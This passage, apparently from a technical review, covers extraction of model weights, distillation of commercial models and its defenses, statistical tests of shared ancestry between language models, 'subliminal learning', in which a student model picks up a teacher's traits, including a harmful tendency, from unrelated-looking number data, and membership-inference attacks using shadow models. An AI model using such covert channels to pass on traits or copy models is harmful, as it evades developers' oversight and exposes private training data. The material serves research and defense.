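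These were the first exact weights that outsiders had obtained from production language models through ordinary queries, but the last layer is a small part of a model, holding about 2 percent of the weights in LLaMA 7B. Khilar argues that the method recovers only this layer because very different weights in earlier layers can produce identical outputs. In a toy model whose inputs varied in only 8 of 64 directions, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. Inputs in real models may vary in a larger share of the available directions, and Khilar leaves the claim unproven for realistic architectures.

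Other researchers are trying to relax the remaining assumptions for smaller networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses networks whose architecture is unknown, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addresses recovering a network when only its output labels are available.

### Imitation on an industrial scale

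Companies that imitate commercial language models don't need the models' weights. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) cites 2026 publications by Anthropic and OpenAI on distillation as a way to extract a model's capabilities without permission.

Anthropic complained that rivals had collected text from Claude through millions of queries, but the number of queries doesn't measure how closely the rivals' models resemble Claude. Public claims about earlier imitation models are usually about how good their answers are, rather than how closely they match the original model's. Vicuna's developers, for example, trained it on 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations and said it reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, which a model can do while making different mistakes from ChatGPT.

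Experiments support the narrower claim that imitation copies behavior on the kinds of questions the developer asked. In the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, five of the six test sets came from collections that had also supplied queries. When the two models share a base, training on outputs can also pass on traits that the text doesn't show. Without a shared base, nobody has shown that large-scale imitation copies a target's weights, or its behavior on topics the developer never asked about. The weights usually can't match, because the imitation model has a different size or architecture. An evaluator therefore can't test a rival's imitation of Claude and assume that Claude would respond the same way to unusual requests.

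### Defenses and their cost

A company can alter its model's answers to make them less useful for training, but customers receive the altered answers too. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measures the effect on both training and answer quality. A 7-billion-weight student learned from a 14-billion-weight target's responses to 10,000 prompts, after one of nine defenses had altered them. The table shows the undefended case and four of the defenses. Some of the target's scores are calculated from the relative losses Jiang reports.

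| Change to the target's responses | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Target's responses, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| At most 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defense that hurt the student much, and it did so only in mathematics. It also made the target's responses much worse for customers, with accuracy falling to 12.6 percent. The defense was supposed to delete the reasoning after the target had solved the problem and leave the final answer in place, so this fall suggests that it often removed or damaged the answer too. The student may then have done badly because it learned from broken answers, not because it lacked the reasoning.

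Several companies show summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this gave little protection against imitation once small student models received further training, though the experiments did not cover the companies' most capable models.

Other defenses try to detect imitation instead of preventing it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that detectors of suspicious queries caught artificially generated ones but mostly missed questions drawn from ordinary collections. Statistical signals hidden in the responses did not consistently carry over to models trained on those responses. Rewriting the responses before training weakened one such signal, but it also made the imitation model less like the original, cutting its fidelity score from 0.377 to 0.173 or lower.

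## Checking for a shared starting point, and what one changes

Two models can resemble each other because one trained on the other's answers or because both started from the same weights. An evaluator who confuses these causes will misjudge what they can learn about a hidden model from a stand-in.

### Three kinds of shared start

The phrase "same starting point" can mean three different things:

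- Same initialization: two runs start from the same random weights, but their data or data order may differ.
- Same seed, rerun: a second run repeats the whole recipe, including the data order, and only rounding differs.
- Same trained base: developers fine-tune two models from one trained model, or fine-tune one of the models from the other.

Models built from the same base resemble each other by far the most. Retraining from the same seed gives a model that behaves hardly more like the original than one trained from a new seed. An auditor who learns which public base a hidden model comes from can therefore build a much closer shadow model than one who learns only the seed.

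### Testing whether two models trained independently

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a statistical test that requires the weights of both models being compared. Its null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the models started from independent random initializations. Two models with different seeds count as independent even if they trained on the same text or one trained on the other's answers.

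The test makes use of the arbitrary order of neurons. Random initialization treats all neurons in a layer alike, and so do the usual training methods. A run could therefore just as easily have produced the same network with its neurons in any other order. If two models are independent, the order in one has nothing to do with the order in the other. The test has four steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
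2. Put one model's neurons in a random order, move their connections with them, and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are T reordered copies.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1).

Suppose T is 99. If 40 of the copies are at least as similar to the second model as the original is, p is 0.41 and there is no sign of a relationship. If none of them are, p is 0.01, which happens only once in a hundred tests of independent models.

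Comparing the cosine with those of reordered copies solves a problem with raw cosines, which can exceed the chance level merely because the weights in both models share a small nonzero average. Reordering leaves that average unchanged, so the average raises the copies' cosines just as much. The billion-weight model rerun from its own seed had a cosine of only 0.110 to the original, but it would count as related because reordering its neurons would lower the cosine to about the level of unrelated models.

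The p-value is valid regardless of what data the models were trained on or how the second model was made, as long as the first model's training treated all neurons alike. For example, it might not be valid if each neuron's learning rate depended on its position in the layer.

Testing thousands of reorderings would be slow, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster version. It pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, as in weight matching, and checks whether the pairing follows the original numbering. In related models, neurons with the same number tend to pair up. In independent models the pairing is random, so its correlation with the original numbering has a known distribution, which gives a p-value for each layer. The researchers can then combine these p-values into one.

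Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public language models with the same architecture as Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the tests classified all 210 correctly. Fine-tuning did little to hide a relationship. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The p-value for this pair was still below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer's number format.

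Similar training did not cause false positives. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data with different initializations and data orders, and compared them at four points during training. The exact tests gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.93.

Comparing the models' next-token probabilities worked much worse. CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on program code, but its probabilities were further from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models were. Kishino and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning changed a model's probabilities more than a new seed did.

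A low p-value alone doesn't show how two models are related. Either may be a fine-tuned version of the other, or both may descend from a third model, and each of these cases violates the null hypothesis.

### Disguised and altered models

Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by reordering its neurons, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that doesn't depend on the original order. In many current language models, each neuron in certain layers has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies the two results. Anyone who reorders these neurons has to move both sets together. The test matches the two models' neurons twice, first using the results from one set of weights and then the results from the other, and checks whether both matchings give the same pairs. If the models are related, the matchings should agree regardless of how the neurons are ordered.

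This version has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 independent pairs its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. On all related pairs they were close to zero. It also works between models of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues used it to find which layers Meta kept when it cut Llama 3.1-8B down to make Llama 3.2-3B.

They also tried a stronger disguise on Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2. They replaced one of these layers at a time with a new layer, twice as wide, trained from random weights to reproduce the old layer's outputs. The test still detected the relationship for all 32 layers. The new neurons must therefore have come to resemble the old ones despite starting from different weights. This is closer to parameter recovery than to ordinary imitation, because the new layer learned from the exact outputs of a single layer instead of the answers of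 a whole model.

In *AWM*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare weight matrices in another way and report perfect results on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics processor.

### Testing a model whose weights are hidden

None of these tests work on a model that outsiders can only query. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a test that needs only a model's outputs. Its developers search for unusual prompts that make a known base model consistently favor certain tokens, then check whether the suspect model favors the same ones. In a trial on five base models and about 700 fine-tuned or compressed versions of them, the test identified most of the descendants and gave almost no false alarms. It can succeed where a general comparison of probabilities fails because it uses only prompts chosen to separate one base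 from all others. The auditor needs a copy of the suspected base to find these prompts, so the test can't identify a base that was never published.

Even models that differ only in their seeds can produce distinguishable text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* that they could tell which of several models had written a text even when all the models had trained on exactly the same data. An auditor with the target's data and recipe could therefore still train a shadow model whose writing is distinguishable from the target's.

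### Traces of the seed

A language model is biased toward certain tokens even before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random tokens to untrained models and recorded which token each model ranked as most likely to come next. Without any bias, each token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 would rank first for about 0.002 percent of inputs. One untrained model with 1.2 billion weights ranked the same token first for up to 10.2 percent of inputs, and changing the seed changed which token this was. The bias was far weaker in a small Llama-type model, where the most common top-ranked token came first for less than 0.1 percent of inputs.

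As with the gradients of wide random networks, the cause is that ReLU activations are never negative, so even unrelated inputs have activations with an average cosine of 1/π. An untrained attention layer roughly averages the activations of all T tokens in a text. This cancels much of what differs between tokens but keeps what they share, which raises the cosine between two texts to T/(T + π − 1), or 0.98 for 128 tokens. Almost every text therefore produces nearly the same activations, and the random weights determine which token those activations favor.

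To test whether this bias survives training, Li, Tong and colleagues fed random inputs to two models and compared the values in their last hidden layers. They checked whether the values rose and fell together more than expected by chance, looking only at positions where both models had unusually high averages. Four small models trained on about 10 billion tokens all matched their own initializations, with p-values below 0.001 in one statistical test and below 0.003 in the other. When they paired a trained model with another seed's initialization, the p-values were between 0.035 and 0.49, although all the models had trained on the same data in the same order.

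These results come from very few pairs, so they are weak evidence of how often the method gives false alarms. The trace also fades. For CodeLlama and Llama 2, the p-value was 0.002, close to the threshold of 0.01 and far larger than the one Zhu and colleagues obtained for the same pair from the weights. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless make a good case for such tests in *SeedPrints*. Researchers usually evaluate ancestry tests on fine-tuned models, where a relationship is much easier to detect, which may make the tests look more reliable than they are.

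A detectable trace of the seed does not mean two models behave alike. Li, Tong and colleagues measured small correlations, and sharing an initialization had no detectable effect on how often billion-weight models refused requests.

### Subliminal learning

A shared base can also affect what a student learns from a teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning.

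In their best-known experiment, they instructed the language model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the instruction, on 10,000 of them. This student then named the owl as its favorite animal much more often than before. The same happened with other animals, and when the teacher produced program code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers. Even a tendency toward harmful behavior passed from teacher to student, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

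The transfer failed when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not affect the preferences of Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Transfer also failed between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which divide text into the same tokens. If the numbers had contained a meaningful reference to owls, other models would probably have responded to it too.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They added meaningless outputs that played no part in the teacher's training. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only these outputs, on images of random noise. It could then recognize digits, although it had never trained on images of digits or on the teacher's digit outputs.

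### Why a shared start makes this possible

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a single small training step. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) derives it for the digit classifier. In simplified form, the argument assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. Let J be the table of slopes of the network's outputs on some input with respect to each weight.

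1. The teacher learns the trait, which changes its weights by a small amount v. Its outputs on the input change by about Jv.
2. The student is still at the starting point, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by exactly this amount, Jv.
3. The student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference. With learning rate η, its weights change by u = ηJᵀJv.
4. The inner product of the two changes is u·v = η vᵀJᵀJv = η‖Jv‖².

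A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. The inner product is zero only if that change had no effect on the teacher's outputs for that input. With several inputs, the student's step is the sum of the steps for each input, so the same result holds.

This also explains how the trait passes to the student. If the teacher took a small gradient step to lower its loss on sentences about loving owls, v points directly against the gradient of that loss. Since u has a non-negative inner product with v, the student's step also lowers this loss or leaves it unchanged to first order, even if the input never mentions owls.

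In an example model with two weights, the teacher's weights change by v = (0.1, 0), and the slopes of the output on some list of numbers are J = (1, 2). The teacher's output on that list therefore rises by 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.01, 0.02). The inner product with v is 0.001, so the student moves in the teacher's direction. But it moves twice as far along the second weight as along the first, even though the teacher never changed the second, because the second weight has more influence on the output. The theorem guarantees only the sign of the inner product, not that the student learns the trait well enough to notice.

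### Where the proof fails for different starting points

Steps 2, 3 and 4 of the proof depend on the shared start. In step 2, a student with its own initialization differs from the teacher in many ways unrelated to the trait, and its first training updates mostly reduce those differences. In steps 3 and 4, such a student has its own table of slopes, so the inner product contains two different tables and is no longer a squared length.

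The second problem alone can reverse the result. Suppose the student starts with the same output the teacher had before learning the trait, but has slopes (−1, 2). To raise its output, the student changes its weights by (−0.01, 0.02). The inner product with v is now −0.001, so the student's output on this list gets closer to the teacher's while its weights move away from the teacher's change.

The starting points can differ in the order of their neurons but must otherwise match. If we reorder the student's neurons before training, gradient descent makes the same changes in the new order, and the student learns the same behavior as it would have otherwise.

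For language models, the starting point in the theorem is the trained base model that teacher and student both start from, not the random initialization of that base. Two models pretrained separately from the same initialization have already moved far apart, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### From one step to a full training run

The theorem covers one small step on the teacher's full outputs, but a student language model takes many steps, sees only sampled tokens, and trains on filtered data. Several groups have studied training under these conditions.

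Kitkana and Arora measured the alignment over many steps in the digit classifier, in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The gradient for matching the extra outputs stayed weakly but positively aligned with the gradient for recognizing digits. When they removed the aligned part from every step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but learned much less about digits. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the theorem operates throughout training, at least in a small network.

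In language models, a teacher's preference passes to the student mostly through a few tokens. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), looked for positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would have predicted different tokens. These "divergence tokens" are rare, but leaving them out of the student's training mostly removed the transfer. They also found that transfer doesn't need links inside the model between certain numbers and certain animals. An earlier explanation relied on such links, proposing that training on a number also makes the linked animal more likely. Paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress the transfer.

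*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transfer to a single direction in the model's activations. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift in activations caused by an instruction such as "You love cats" and used it as a steering vector, which is a vector added to a language model's residual stream to change its behavior. Adding the vector to an uninstructed teacher made its numbers pass on the preference, and removing it from an instructed teacher almost eliminated the transfer. The students' activations shifted in a similar direction during training, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference.

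This account also predicts which traits transfer. In Qwen2.5, steering vectors for four of 16 animals didn't change the model's stated preference, and students did not pick up a preference for any of those four. The account could also explain why transfer fails between models with different bases. A steering vector changes which numbers a model produces, but in a way specific to that model. Blank and colleagues found that adding a trait's vector to Qwen2.5 made it better at predicting the numbers from its own instructed copy, while adding the corresponding vector to OLMo, which has a different base, made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

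Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the account is incomplete, because the vector doesn't explain the whole effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also reports a result that conflicts with the account. Students imitated the steering vector when their teachers were steered, but not when their teachers were instructed, which is the usual case.

### How fragile the effect is

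The transfer depends heavily on how the student trains. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with training a low-rank adapter (LoRA). An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions its changes can have. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves. The rate before training was 8.9 percent.

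| Adapter rank | Same system prompt as in training | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The system prompt is a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, and here it gives the model's name and maker. Most of the effect disappeared without it. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt, they recovered most of the effect for two other animals. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer.

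Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models. Plain gradient descent produced no transfer either, even with an adapter and a similarly low training loss, while Adam did. They mention that another group got transfer with plain gradient descent by adjusting its settings, but they could not reproduce this. Blank and colleagues saw transfer in Llama 3.1, but Nief and colleagues did not.

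These failures are consistent with the theorem, which is about plain gradient descent on all weights and allows the student's movement toward the teacher to be too small to matter. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) studies why the signal is so weak that experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples. It treats the student as estimating the teacher's steering vector from noisy data. In the example with two weights, the student moved mostly along the weight with more influence on the output. Fisher whitening, a mathematical correction for such unequal influence, brought the direction learned in a single step substantially closer to the teacher's.

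Adapters can't explain the whole phenomenon, because it appears in the digit classifiers, which have none. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so we can't tell whether it uses adapters.

### Matching output layers instead of matching weights

Brockers and colleagues challenge the claim that teacher and student need the same initialization. Their digit classifier has two separate output layers, one for the ten digits and one for the meaningless extra outputs. They gave various parts of the student new random weights before it trained on noise:

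| Part of the student with new random weights | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Weaker transfer, but it returns with enough extra outputs |
| Layer for the extra outputs | Transfer mostly disappears |
| Layer for the digits | No better than guessing |

Transfer still occurred when the student had one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network, as long as both of its output layers matched the teacher's initial ones.

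The theorem can't explain this, because the hidden layers start from different weights. Brockers and colleagues give another explanation. Each extra output is a fixed weighted sum of the 256 features in the last hidden layer, so a student that matches m extra outputs has to reproduce the teacher's features along m directions. The student's digit layer has the teacher's initial weights, and the teacher's digit layer hardly changes direction during training, so the student's digit layer can use the features the student has learned. Roughly m/256 of the teacher's signal gets through. That is about 4 percent with 10 extra outputs and half with 128, which is why more extra outputs help.

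A new random digit layer makes this impossible, because it is equally likely to attach the ten labels in any order. Accuracy averaged over many such students is exactly 10 percent, although a single student can exceed 20 percent by chance.

An identical initialization wasn't always enough either. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the student's accuracy collapsed even though it started from the teacher's exact initial weights. Noise in the gradients had turned the output layers away from their starting directions.

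### What is left of the requirement

In the digit classifier, subliminal learning required teacher and student to share the random weights of both output layers, but not the whole initialization. Two networks that start from different seeds don't share these weights, so subliminal learning between ordinary separate runs should still fail.

The question is open for language models. A language model has a single output layer for all tokens, so the layer that produces numbers also produces the names of animals. Brockers and colleagues suggest that models with sufficiently similar output layers might pass on traits even if their hidden layers differ, and that this could happen within a family of models. The failed transfers between GPT-4.1, mini and nano don't resolve the question, because these models use the same tokens but may have quite different output weights, and both explanations would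 then predict failure. A better test would be to give two separately trained language models the same output layer and see whether a trait passes between them.

The successful language model experiments described here used a teacher and student with the same trained base. They support the claim that a shared base makes transfer possible under some training methods, which is narrower than the usual claim. They don't show that a shared random initialization would be enough. A failed transfer is poor evidence that two models have separate origins, because a different system prompt or adapter rank can make transfer fail even between copies of the same model.

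## Using shadow models to infer whether a record was in the training data

To test whether a record was in a hidden model's training data, an auditor trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, then checks which group the hidden model resembles more. The auditor needs this comparison because models usually have a lower loss on records they trained on, but they also do well on easy records they have never seen.

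Shokri and colleagues made this comparison by training another classifier on the shadow models' outputs, labeled "in" or "out". *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) replaced the classifier with the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), a statistical test for each record. LiRA is still the main benchmark for newer methods, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

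### A likelihood-ratio example

LiRA assumes that a record's loss follows one normal distribution across models that trained on it and another across models that did not. Each distribution has a mean and a standard deviation, so the auditor estimates four numbers per record. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at the target's loss, divided by the height of the second. Suppose the shadow models give these figures for two photographs:

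| | Unusual photograph | Ordinary photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in models trained with it (mean, standard deviation) | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.10, 0.05 |
| Loss in models trained without it | 1.1, 0.2 | 0.12, 0.05 |
| Loss in the target | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.1 |

For the unusual photograph, the target's loss is 0.5 standard deviations above the first mean and 2.5 below the second. Both curves have the same width, so the ratio is exp((2.5² − 0.5²)/2) = e³, or about 20. The target's loss on the ordinary photograph is even lower, but this is almost no evidence of membership, because every model has a low loss on that photograph.

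The auditor also needs a threshold. Suppose they call the unusual photograph a member whenever the ratio is at least 20, which means a loss of 0.6 or less. The test correctly flags 69 percent of the models that trained on the photograph (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 0.6 percent of those that did not (the false-positive rate). If both curves are accurate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test based on the loss has a higher true-positive rate at the same false-positive rate.

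The probability that the photograph was a member also depends on how common members are among the records the auditor tests. With a ratio of 20, the probability is about 95 percent if half of those records are members, and 20/(20 + 99), or about 17 percent, if one in a hundred is.

Losses can't be negative, so they don't quite follow a normal distribution. LiRA instead uses log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the correct class, because this quantity is closer to normal. Auditors reuse the same shadow models for many records by training each model on a random half of a large pool. With 256 models, any given record is in the training data of about 128 and absent from the rest. A version that takes less computation uses only models trained without the record and tests whether the target model fits the record unusually well.

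### Why the test survives different weights

The shadow models have different weights from the target, but the test uses only the probability of the correct class, and output number k means class k in every model.

The target doesn't have to agree with any single shadow model either. The test treats the target as one more network trained with the same recipe, so random differences between runs only widen the two curves, which weakens the evidence without biasing it. If the standard deviations for the unusual photograph were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ratio would fall from 20 to about 2. Training the shadow models with the wrong recipe is a bigger problem, because it can shift both curves away from where the target's would be.

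### Tests on internal layers

Some models run on phones or are free to download, so anyone can read their weights and activations. Earlier tests that applied shadow models to internal layers often did no better than tests on outputs, even though the extra information should help an auditor. To find out why, Cretu and colleagues trained a four-layer image classifier, the target, on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images. They then retrained it with one or more changes and measured the Euclidean distance between the original and retrained weights in each layer. As a baseline, they randomly reordered the target's neurons.

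| Difference from the target | Distance, first layer | Distance, third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Other data order | 3.42 | 21.51 |
| Other dropout choices | 3.52 | 21.25 |
| Disjoint training data from the same source | 5.11 | 24.24 |
| Everything except the initialization | 5.17 | 24.92 |
| Other initialization only | 12.09 | 30.46 |
| Everything | 12.44 | 30.98 |
| None, but neurons randomly reordered | 11.81 | 31.87 |

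In the first layer, most of the distance comes from the initialization. A network with a different initialization is about as far from the target as a shuffled copy of the target. In the third layer, which is much larger, changing only the data order produces two thirds of the distance that shuffling does.

Knowing the target's initialization would therefore help an auditor a lot with a network this small, but it might not help with a large one. The billion-weight language model, when retrained from its own seed, ended almost as far from the original as a model trained from a new seed.

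To measure the effect on membership tests, Cretu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize members using the 500 activations in the second-to-last layer. They report the AUC, the probability that a test gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Source of the classifier's training examples | AUC |
|---|---|
| The target itself, using records whose membership is known | 0.805 |
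| Ten shadow models with the target's initialization | 0.750 |
| Ten shadow models with other initializations | 0.509 |
| The same, neurons matched by weights from the input layer up | 0.581 |
| The same, neurons matched by activations | 0.652 |
| The same, neurons matched by weights from the output layer down | 0.813 |

The activations clearly contain information about membership, but ordinary shadow models did not help extract it, because a rule learned about neuron 17 in a shadow model is useless if neuron 17 does something else in the target.

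Neuron matching fully restored the test's performance, but only when it started at the output layer and worked down. The output neurons are already in the right order because they stand for the classes, so matching can begin by comparing how strongly each neuron in the layer below is connected to "cat", "ship" and so on. Matching from the input layer up has to get two other layers right before it reaches that one, and its errors probably add up. The final 0.813 is slightly higher than the 0.805 from the target itself, but the difference is within the margin of error, and ten shadow models also supply more training examples than one target. A larger network, VGG16, showed the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.686 from the target, 0.525 from unmatched shadow models and 0.670 after matching from the output layer down.

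The matched networks still had quite different weights. In the third layer, the matching that restored the test reduced the distance between their weights only from 30.98 to 30.37. The test depends on neurons with similar roles being in the same positions, which is possible even when their incoming weights are far apart.

The drop was much smaller for tests on parameter gradients. With gradients from the second-to-last layer, the AUC was 0.810 using the target and 0.806 using unmatched shadow models. With gradients from the last layer, it fell from 0.837 to 0.789, and matching raised it to 0.834. Cretu and colleagues think gradients hold up better because members and non-members differ in the length of their gradients. If a network already fits a record, small changes to its weights barely affect its error on that record, so the gradient is short, and reordering the neurons doesn't change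 its length.

Access to the weights improved the results only moderately. A test on outputs alone had an AUC of 0.815. Adding gradients and other internal signals from the last layer raised this to 0.837, or 0.860 with matched neurons. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best test with matching found 12.3 percent of the members, compared with 7.2 percent for outputs alone. Matching made no significant difference on three of the five combinations of network and dataset. The small network was easy to attack because it classified 99.9 percent of its training images correctly but only 67.5 percent of new ones.

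### The wrong settings, architecture or data

Outsiders often don't know the target's hyperparameters, such as its learning rate and batch size. They can instead choose the settings that make the shadow models most accurate, but this can make the membership test much weaker. Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, tried this approach on image classifiers that they had fine-tuned from public models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the membership test found only a quarter as many training records as it did with the target's own settings.

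The problem is that equally accurate models can differ in confidence. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 99 percent has a loss of 0.01, and one that gives it 70 percent has a loss of 0.36, but both are right. Pradhan and colleagues therefore match the losses instead:

1. Find several candidate settings by tuning models on the outsider's own data.
2. Train at least one model with each candidate.
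3. Compute the losses of the target and of each candidate model on the same records, and fit a normal distribution to each set of losses.
4. Keep the settings whose distribution is closest to the target's.

They measure closeness by the KL divergence, which for two normal distributions is

½ [(μ_S − μ_T)²/σ_S² + σ_T²/σ_S² − ln(σ_T²/σ_S²) − 1]

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, T is the target and S is the shadow model. With this method, the test found nearly as many members as it did with the target's own training settings, and 16 candidates with one model each were enough. A company therefore gains little privacy by keeping those settings secret.

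Giving the shadow models a different architecture from the target's weakened the test far more. It lost about 93 percent of its detections at the same false-positive rate, even after the losses had been matched. Pradhan and colleagues used a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, which process images in very different ways. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) also covers smaller differences, using plain convolutional networks of different depths and residual networks of different widths. Shadow models from the target's own family weakened the test very little, but larger mismatches could weaken it a lot. An auditor who knows the target's family but not its exact size can therefore expect the test to work fairly well.

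Shadow models also need to differ from one another. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, tried to save computing time by copying trained shadow models and deleting some of each copy's weights at random. The copies helped less than new shadow models would have. Some copies' outputs no longer resembled the target's, and the membership test became less accurate as the resemblance weakened. Others resembled the target closely enough but added little variety. The test worked best when every shadow model was trained on its own random selection of records.

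A change in data source affects shadow models' outputs more than their weights. Cretu and colleagues trained a target model to recognize smiles in photographs of older people, then trained shadow models mostly on younger faces. These shadow models' weights were about as far from the target's as those of shadow models trained on older faces, so the change of data did not make the neurons harder to match. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, review earlier work on outputs, in which thresholds set on shadow models transferred poorly to other datasets and architectures, and even mild mismatches could raise the false-positive rate.

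### Using an imitation model to reconstruct a record's loss history

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, developed a test that needs only one shadow model and relies on how a record's loss changes during training. A non-member with a very low final loss is usually an easy record that the network could handle early on, while a member with the same final loss may be a hard record that the network learned gradually.

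An outsider can't observe the target model's training, so Liu and colleagues train an imitation model on the target's outputs and measure the record's loss after each epoch. They do the same for the shadow model, even though they have its real loss history, so that the histories for both models come from the same process. They then train a classifier on the shadow model's records to distinguish the loss histories of members from those of non-members.

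Liu and colleagues tested the method on CINIC-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. It found 5.3 percent of the members, compared with 5.0 percent for LiRA with 256 shadow models and at most 0.6 percent for five older methods. This target model was badly overfitted too. It classified 97 percent of its training images correctly, but only 61 percent of new ones.

The imitation model has to be trained on many of the target's outputs. With 20,000 images instead of 220,000, the imitation model was just as accurate, but the test found only 1.8 percent of the members. The imitation model's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much information about membership it contains.

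Liu and colleagues report that their method also beat the older ones when the outsider's models had a different architecture from the target or were trained on data from a different source. This shows that their method works better than the older ones under such a mismatch, but not that the mismatch has no effect on it. However, the imitation model learns directly from the target's answers, so some of the evidence comes from the target itself even if the shadow model is a poor match.

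### How reliable a positive result is

Many of the targets described so far were overfitted, and in most experiments the researchers set the threshold using the target's own members and non-members. A real auditor doesn't know which records are members, so they have to set the threshold using shadow models. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated LiRA under this restriction on CIFAR-10, using each of 256 models in turn as the target and aiming for a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The last column of the table assumes that 1 percent of the tested records are members.

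| How the target was trained | Test accuracy | Members found | Flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe from the original LiRA experiments | 93.6% | 3.99% | 95% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 0.22% | 67% |
| The same measures, starting from a pretrained network | 97.0% | 0.08% | 49% |

The measures against overfitting include more random image changes, dropout and a stronger penalty on large weights. They made the test much weaker and the classifier slightly better. In the last row, an average of about half the flagged records were false alarms, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points across targets. The pretrained network also had a different architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference between the last two rows.

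One problem is that the threshold does not transfer well between models. With the stronger measures, the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033 percent, more than 30 times the intended rate. Members and non-members have similar losses in models with these measures, so the result depends on rare extreme values that differ from run to run.

Without running any attack, a model's owner can estimate the risk by dividing the average loss on test data by the average loss on training data. Jebreel and Sánchez found that this ratio closely tracked LiRA's success. It was 71 under the original recipe, although the gap in accuracy was only about 6 points, and below 2 in the other two cases.

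They also checked whether repeating the test with new seeds flags the same records. They trained 12 sets of 256 models, using the same settings and the stronger measures against overfitting, and for each set listed every image that the test correctly flagged at least once. Two lists shared 954 images on average, out of 2,142 that appeared on either one, an overlap of about 50 percent. Only 367 images were on all 12 lists, out of 4,833 that appeared on at least one, or 7.6 percent. When the sets also differed in architecture and other settings, the overlap fell to 2.5 percent.

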